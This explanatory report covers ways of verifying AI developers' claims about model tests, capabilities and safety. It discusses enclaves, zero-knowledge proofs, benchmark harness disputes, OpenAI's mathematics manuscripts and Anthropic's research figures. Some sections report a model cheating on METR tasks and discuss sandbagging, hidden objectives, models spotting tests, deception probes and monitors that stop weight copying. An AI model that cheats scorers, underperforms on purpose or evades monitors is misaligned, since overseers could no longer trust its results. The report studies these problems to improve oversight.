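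Compression could also make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The compressed model did worse than the full one on MMLU, and it might do worse on a hacking test too. The enclave can attest that Lab A made the compressed version from the full one, but not that the two are equally good at hacking.

Lab A's own harness would be hard to include. If Lab A loaded it encrypted and nobody else had read it, the harness could cut every attempt short, and the chip would still put a valid signature on the meaningless score. The reviewer would have to read the harness and approve its hash, or Lab A would have to accept the reviewer's harness. A hacking test also needs target computers for the model to attack, whereas the prototype's three tests required only text answers.

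Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave, so that trust could be misplaced. If the parties repeated the test on chips from several makers, a forger would have to defeat all of them, but a thief could steal the model or the questions by breaking only one.

### Spot checks on large models

If a model is too large for an enclave, the enclave can check small parts of the model's work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a private model (train it further on the customers' own data) and then run it. These customers cannot see the model, so they cannot tell whether the provider did the work.

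AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps of training. The provider runs everything on its normal machines, stores the values that pass between blocks, and sends the customer their hashes. Once the hashes have arrived, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the provider's side reruns those blocks and reports to the customer whether the results match.

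For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this made training 11% to 36% slower, depending on the size of the blocks. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Training entirely inside an enclave took about 31 times as long as normal, even for a small image model.

The chance of catching a provider that cheats depends on how much of the work it falsifies. If it has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random catches it about 65% of the time. If it has falsified only one block, ten checks catch it 1% of the time. Random checks can therefore easily catch a provider that skips half of the training but are likely to miss a small change at a single step.

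Another difficulty is that different machines round slightly differently, so the enclave has to accept small mismatches when it checks a model's answers. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, these mismatches are large enough to hide deliberate tampering. They recommend a more precise format as the minimum for checking answers.

Lab A's regulator could use spot checks like these to test whether the model now in public use has the same hash as the model described in the safety report. The checks would not show whether that model was tested well.

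### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. For Lab A, the statement might be "the model whose weights we committed to on 1 March gives these answers to these questions, and forty per cent of the answers are correct."

In a simplified version of such a proof, Lab A encodes all of the many additions and multiplications in a model's calculation in a polynomial and commits to it. The checker then picks a random point and asks for the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation almost always gives the wrong value. If *d* is a million and the checker chooses from 2^124 points, a false calculation passes less than once in 10^31 attempts.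 Lab A also mixes in random numbers so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to models' test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A developer publishes its model's answers to a test, a proof for each answer, and a hash of the weights. With a further proof, it can publish the total score while keeping the individual answers private. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny even then, each proof took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes. Every new token needs its own proof, so proving a reply of 1,000 tokens would have taken about 32 days unless the developer ran many proofs in parallel. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

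Later systems handle far larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters, then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a calculation by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a sequence of 4,096 tokens. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proves calculations by Llama 4 Maverick, one of the largest models with a reported proving speed.

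| System | Parameters in the model | Reported speed | Whether it hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

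The systems ran on different machines and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. A Sable proof covers a whole reply but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a private model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment supports a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit.

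Proving a calculation still takes much longer than doing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce a proof as its own software takes to run the model. *zkComposer* (2026) measured a wider gap for an earlier system, zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token reply that the same machine had generated in under a tenth of a second. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes industry systems for such proofs as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary model serving.

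For a one-off safety test, the delay may be acceptable. Lab A gave its model ten attempts at each of forty exercises. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens, so if each attempt were that long, proving all 400 would take about 44 hours on one GPU for a model of that size. However, a long hacking session can exceed 16,384 tokens. The proof also covers only the model's calculations, so Lab A could invent the target computers' replies and the proof would still be valid. An enclave that ran the target computers and signed their replies would help.

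These systems also prove how a modified version of the model behaves. Sable and FlashProve first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic to avoid differences in rounding. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Lab A would have to release the converted model, or give separate evidence that the conversion had not weakened the model's hacking skills.

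### Chips designed for private evaluation

Rival states, or companies that distrust every existing chip maker, may want hardware designed to verify claims. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. The enclosure would erase the secret keys the hardware uses to sign its records if anyone tried to open it. The second processor could confirm that a model had scored below a threshold on an automated test without disclosing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

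Nobody has yet built this system in full. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also warned that those chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection, but users would also have to trust the factory to follow it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors take apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. If someone had secretly added 1,000 compromised devices, this would catch at least one about 63% of the time. A single compromised device would usually go undetected, and one may be enough to steal a model. They also suggest that two rival blocs could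 each supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the processors disagreed.

### What these proofs leave open

Even if Lab A obtained a valid proof that a model with a certain hash solved eleven of forty exercises, readers of its original sentence would still have four questions.

Technical methods can largely establish whether this is the model that people use. Enclaves can attach an attestation to each reply, and South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the developer to prove which model produced a given answer. If Lab A secretly used another model for one answer in a hundred, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it, provided Lab A could not predict which answers users would challenge.

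Lab A switched off the model's refusals for the test. If the refusals come from training, the tested and released models have different weights and so different hashes. Lab A would then have to commit to both models and prove how it made one from the other. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol does this for compression, and they say it could also cover fine-tuning.

A proof can establish which harness the testers used and how many attempts they allowed, but it can't rule out a better harness. Lab A could go further by letting several outside teams run their own harnesses on the hidden model inside an enclave, and publishing the highest score. This would make a weak test less likely, but someone could still find a better method later. A developer might also train its model to do badly on tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and think that proving a model had no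 such training would be hard without exposing private details.

None of these techniques can show whether a test measures the danger that prompted the rule. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats this as a separate problem from verifying the score. Experts have to argue that question from other evidence, including what is known about the limits of behavioural tests.

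**Did Lab A leave out a worse result?** Readers can notice a missing result if Lab A commits in advance to a list of the tests it plans to run. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts, before the model is loaded, so there would be a record of a test that started but never reported a result. Without such a record, Lab A could run the same test five times and publish only the lowest score.

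Neither measure covers a test that Lab A ran outside the system. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing work from searching for undeclared work, which requires an account of every relevant machine. Their methods are designed to detect projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so they would probably miss a hidden cyber test, which needs far less computing. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are among the easiest of the approaches they examine to set up, because neither needs new technology.

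## Statements about what a model can do

Lab A would like its model to score low on a test of dangerous hacking and high on almost everything else. A low score on the hacking test may mean that the testers did not try hard enough. To get high scores on other tests, Lab A may have picked the best of many runs, used an unusually helpful harness, or tested a version of the model that nobody can buy. Readers need much the same details to check either kind of score.

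### Seven details to ask for

Suppose Lab A advertises that its model "solves 80% of professional programming tasks." The table shows what a reader would need to know and how much of it Lab A could plausibly withhold as a trade secret.

| Detail | What Lab A would have to state | Whether a trade secret could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, and whether customers get the same one | Not the version, though perhaps how its training differed |
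| Harness | The tools, memory and instructions the model had, and the score without them | The design, if rivals do not know it, but not its effect on the score |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each task, whether the best or the average counts, and how many tasks Lab A tried in all | Hardly ever |
| Cost | The price or computing time per task, including failed tries | Perhaps internal computing figures, but not the price at public rates |
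| Scoring rule | What counts as solved, and what happens if the model cheats | No |
| Contamination | Whether the questions or answers were in the training data, and how Lab A looked for them | Perhaps the data sources, but not the outcome of the search |
| Who ran it | The tester, who paid, and who could block publication | No |

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve about 20% of such tasks with one attempt, and about 89% with ten independent attempts if only the best one counts.

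Contamination is hard to rule out, because a search of the training data for the exact questions will miss paraphrases. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk, but then readers have to trust the tester, which is one reason to ask who paid for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics test, became public only after OpenAI had achieved a record result on it.

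### The Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A case from April 2025 shows why the model version matters. LMArena runs a public leaderboard for which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it in second place. Meta had entered what its announcement called an "experimental chat version", but it released a different model for download.

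LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also revised its policies on what developers may submit and added the released model, which came 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants.

The score was real, and an attentive reader could have noticed the word "experimental". But most people read a leaderboard to choose a model, and the one in second place was not available to them. Customising a model to please voters may involve trade secrets, but Meta could have written "this is not the version we are releasing" without revealing them. OpenAI had a similar problem with its o3 model. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the final version performed worse than the preview it had tested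 earlier.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

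| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score and approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (score and approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra did far better with these features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort.

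OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Turning on two settings that address these problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do.

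ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 62.7% is therefore the relevant score for comparing developers, and the 99.9% for a customer who will use OpenAI's settings.

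In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. That is fair for the results with the Provider Adapter, but OpenAI did not name the harness in that sentence, and with the standard harness Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum.

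A worse comparison then spread in the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness and Astra had not. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. Both scores were true, but comparing them greatly exaggerated how much the model had improved.

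The scoring rule can also mislead readers. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which makes a score of 62.7% look well below human level. But the score also depends on how few actions a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

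ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so part of the test remains secret. OpenAI may well regard that reasoning as commercially valuable, since a rival could learn from it. The secrecy does little to prevent checking, because outsiders can repeat the test on the public games, using the testing software that ARC Prize publishes and the same settings, which OpenAI sells to its customers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses.

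### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this length is the estimated time a human would need, not the time the model spends working. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

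| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, which leaves three successes out of five. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than 50 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

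Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longer tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The best rule for scoring attempts that cheat depends on the claim. A customer wants the work done properly, so an attempt that only fooled the scorer should count as a failure. For a safety claim, that rule could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The same choice would arise in Lab A's cyber test if the model found an exercise's hidden string in the scoring files without hacking the target. Lab A should decide beforehand whether such cases count towards its threshold, and publish the totals with and without them.

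METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. A headline giving only "11 hours" or "over 270 hours" would be a half-truth because it would leave that out. According to R&D World, METR had access to Sol's raw written reasoning before release, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. Such access to confidential material can help a tester recognise a dishonest solution that looks fine in the final answer.

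### Proofs from a secret model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. Outsiders can check many of them without access to the model, because a proof's correctness does not depend on who or what wrote it.

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run the check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a version, which would be about 156 of the 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a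 lower figure of 127 solved problems with checking code, perhaps because it left out partial results.

The computer confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as stated in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem mathematicians wanted. For example, if the code mistakenly included the assumption that a number was both even and odd, it would be possible to "prove" anything about that number, because no such number exists. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

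The proofs without a Lean version were at greater risk of error. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument all three relied on, and it revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (Fakti.bg) reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) credits outside experts.

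OpenAI had warned readers that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data. Critics thought the warning was not enough. Alex Townsend of Cornell University, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one had formal verification.

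#### When the code and the paper differ

In September OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It published a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI's claim that the problem is solved could therefore be true even if Lean never checked the written proof.

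Outsiders received only the code for OpenAI's next large claim. On 26 October the company said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published the code, about a million lines long, but not the written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

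This is enough to check the narrow claim that the theorem holds. The theorem covers only the first of the two parts of the official Yang–Mills problem, so "OpenAI solved Yang–Mills" would be false. Nobody had given a reason for withholding the written proof. Its logic was already public as code, so it would be hard to argue that the text was a trade secret unless it also revealed how the model works.

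In late November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, with Lean code, of a conjecture from 1979 about which calculations are inherently hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed checks by three independently written programs. Using three programs guards against a fault in any one of them, though mathematicians would still need to read the formal statement.

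### Whether the model found the proofs unaided

Even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript resulted from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

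The prompts would help readers check what the model did, because a prompt can contain a hint or even the main idea. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI set up in September, had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, and to avoid turning the results into marketing. Engadget wrote that OpenAI did not release the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found them for ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. One line of the prompt, quoted by thezvi, told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". That line encourages the model without giving it mathematical help, and a rival would probably gain little from it. The model's full reasoning is more likely to be a trade secret, since rivals could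 use it to train their own models.

Some mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against expert opinion. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than OpenAI has claimed, but nobody may have tried to solve some of the "open problems" before.

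OpenAI has wrongly described problems as unsolved before. In October 2025 one of its managers wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a website of Erdős problems had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. OpenAI was more careful when it announced ten further results in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model produced the mathematical arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

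#### The Navier–Stokes dispute

People can dispute where an idea came from even when nobody questions the proof. The night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, said they had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress in the preceding week and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem independently, by totally different means.

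OpenAI dates the start of its effort to 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This is close to the week in question, so the date alone does not show what OpenAI's staff knew when they set the model to work. Dated prompts and internal messages could show this, and an outside reviewer could read them in confidence. If OpenAI had published a hash of its first prompt on 1 September, it could now prove what that prompt contained.

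The model's solution used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. This does not refute OpenAI's claim that the model worked "unaided", because human mathematicians also build on published work, but an honest account of the result would name Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

#### The problems that the model did not solve

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results for 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, about 234 problems, and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted. Solving that many open problems would still be extraordinary, but a reader who hears that the model "solved 372 open problems" cannot tell that it also failed on thousands.

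Failed attempts also add to the computing power used per published result. OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid services. If each failed attempt took just as long, the total is about 32 hours per published result. Willison (2026) had made a similar point in August about OpenAI's claim that each of its ten earlier results cost less than $2,000, since OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems. Their titles would reveal little about how the model works, though they would show rivals where it is weak.

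The proofs also do not establish that the new model is better than older ones. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this objection to an earlier result, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in geometry. A mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because someone who knows that a conjecture is false can steer a model towards a disproof. A fairer test would give both models the same problems, prompts and computing power before anyone knew the answers.

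### How much of its research Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and it disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can rerun a Lean proof, but they cannot repeat this measurement, because the evidence is internal work that Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect.

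A model may be a reasonable choice of rater, because it can read far more records than a person and applies the same instructions to all of them. But it may share the blind spots of the system it is rating, or accept that system's account of who did what. Suppose Claude led 180 out of 1,000 pieces of work, or 18%. If the rater recognised 90% of those and wrongly counted 12% of the rest as led by Claude, it would report about 260, or 26%.

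The February figure of under 1% is some evidence against an error of this kind, because a rater that wrongly counted 12% of other work would have reported at least that much in February too. If the same rater scored both months with the same instructions, the rise probably reflects a real change in the work or in how staff and models recorded it. The comparison is much weaker if Anthropic changed the rater between them.

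The word "leads" needs the same attention as the number. A reader could take it to mean that Claude chooses the research questions, or only that it plans and carries out a task assigned by a person. The total could also count hours, projects or tasks, and in a count of tasks, many small ones could outweigh a few important projects.

Anthropic could make the figure checkable without publishing its research. An outside reviewer could draw 400 pieces of work at random, read them in confidence, and rate them without seeing the model's ratings. For a share of about 26%, a sample that size has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The reviewer could then publish the result, the rating instructions and how often people and the model disagreed, without revealing to rivals what Anthropic is working on.

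### The enzyme and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described, but their experiments cannot show how much Claude contributed.

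Anthropic said only that Claude "helped", which is more modest than claiming it made the discovery alone. But the word would be accurate whether Claude had proposed the central idea or done little more than organise what the group already knew. A checkable version would state what the researchers gave Claude, what Claude added, and which of its suggestions were new to them.

The group's conversations with Claude could settle this. They are not trade secrets in Claude's design, but Anthropic has a duty to protect its users' unpublished work, so it should not release them without the group's permission. The group could let an independent biologist compare the conversations with its earlier notes. If the central finding already appeared in those notes, Anthropic would have to credit the group with it and limit its claim to what Claude added.

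## Statements about safety, and the laws against false ones

A developer that exaggerates what its model can do mostly misleads customers and investors, but one that exaggerates how safe the model is can also harm people who never use it. Safety claims are harder to check than capability claims because they combine several kinds of statement.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose Lab A adds to its report, "This model is safe enough to release." That sentence depends on four claims.

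| Part | What Lab A is claiming | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model solved eleven of forty exercises | Fully, from the logs or by repeating the test |
| Inference to behaviour | A model with that score could do little damage in a real attack | Partly, by comparing test scores with what models do in real use |
| Safeguards | Refusals and monitoring will stop most people who try to misuse the model | Partly, by attacking the safeguards, though a failed attack shows only that these attackers failed |
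| Acceptable risk | The remaining danger is small enough to justify release | Not as a fact, but readers can ask who decided, by what standard and on what evidence |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a coding model's test results separately from what OpenAI inferred from them. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. On CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, against 87% for its predecessor. The card then lists what each test misses. Hacking puzzles measure isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network in the third test has no defenders to interrupt an attack. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

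Outsiders can rerun CVE-Bench, but they can only argue about whether a high score means the model could attack a well-defended company. OpenAI made that argument easier to assess by stating the weaknesses of its evidence.

Claims about safeguards need the same care. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to a less capable model. If Lab A had similar monitors and wrote that they "block 95% of malicious requests", the claim could be true but still reassure readers too much. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one past the monitors. Lab A would need to say whether it also bans accounts after repeated attempts.

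Whether a risk is acceptable depends on values as well as evidence. Lab A earns money from a release, while a hospital that never bought the model may bear part of the risk. Lab A cannot prove that its judgement is correct, but it can name the people who made the decision, publish the standard they used and report the strongest objection they heard.

### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

The inference from tests to behaviour is the target of Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

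1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and lacks catastrophic abilities.
2. Developers mostly offer behavioural evidence, which records what a model does in tests. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. A model that hides a dangerous trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
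4. Behavioural tests therefore cannot verify that the trait is absent, however well the testers do their work.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a particular ability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

The premise about identical records holds only for a model that hides the trait perfectly. If a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and the tests would expose half of all such models, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 5%. If the tests would expose none, it stays at 10%. Testers can estimate the exposure rate by building models with hidden objectives and counting how many their tests catch, but a model that acquired its objective by accident might hide it differently. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use. The conclusion is therefore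 right if "verify" means something close to proof, but behavioural tests can still provide evidence.

When Lab A says that its model stayed below the threshold, it is partly claiming that the model lacks a capability. Solving eleven exercises does not prove that the model cannot solve twenty. Better elicitation can correct for a weak harness, but it may not reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. Lab A can fully support the narrower claim that its testers could not get the model above eleven.

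California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight, and to summarise the assessments they carry out. It never mentions hidden objectives. A developer could comply by reporting its tests honestly and stating what they cannot show. Seth and Sankarapu's premise about what laws expect is therefore too strong for SB 53, which they rate as one of the worst mismatches between evidence and claims. Their paper does distinguish satisfying a law from verifying a claim, but it wrongly states that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

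#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One example is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to detect signs of a concept, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, if deception were as rare as one response in 1,000, a probe would still flag about ten honest responses for each deceptive one.

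They propose a voluntary trial in which the developer would supply three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that identifies which parts of the model produce a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure enclave, check it against minimum standards set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the check failed. They think probes and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

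They say the strongest objection is that this could replace one kind of weak assurance with another, because a probe might detect something that usually accompanies deception instead of deception itself. They answer that three methods are less likely to all be wrong than one is. Using three helps only if the methods fail for different reasons, and they acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass the checks.

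Another objection is that developers should aim for *control*, limiting the harm a model can do even if it has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control addresses a different question. They are right, but that question may be a better one for a public statement to address. "Our monitors would stop the model from copying its own weights" is easier to test than "our model has no wish to copy them", because a person can play a hostile model, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

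### Models that work inside the developer

A developer may use its most capable models internally before selling them, or never sell them, so outsiders cannot test its claims about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, testing other models or producing training data. It proposes that developers publish a general report and give sensitive details in confidence to a regulator or a trusted evaluator.

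| Subject | What the public could see | What a regulator or evaluator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broadly how internal models differ from those on sale | Exact computing time, and links between models before release |
| Use | The general kinds of work that models do | Where they work in the training process, and how independently |
| Safeguards | A general description of the protections | The design of specific monitors, and any weaknesses found |
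| Governance | Forbidden uses, and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Some facts would be disclosed to neither. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments there were, how long each had run and how long the tasks were, but gave these questions lower priority. Their list does not require a developer to hand over its weights.

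They would start with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models differ in ability from public ones
- which safeguards cover internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

The disclosure about ability would cover Lab A's unreleased model, which is far better at hacking than the one on sale. For sensitive information about how models are related, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay.

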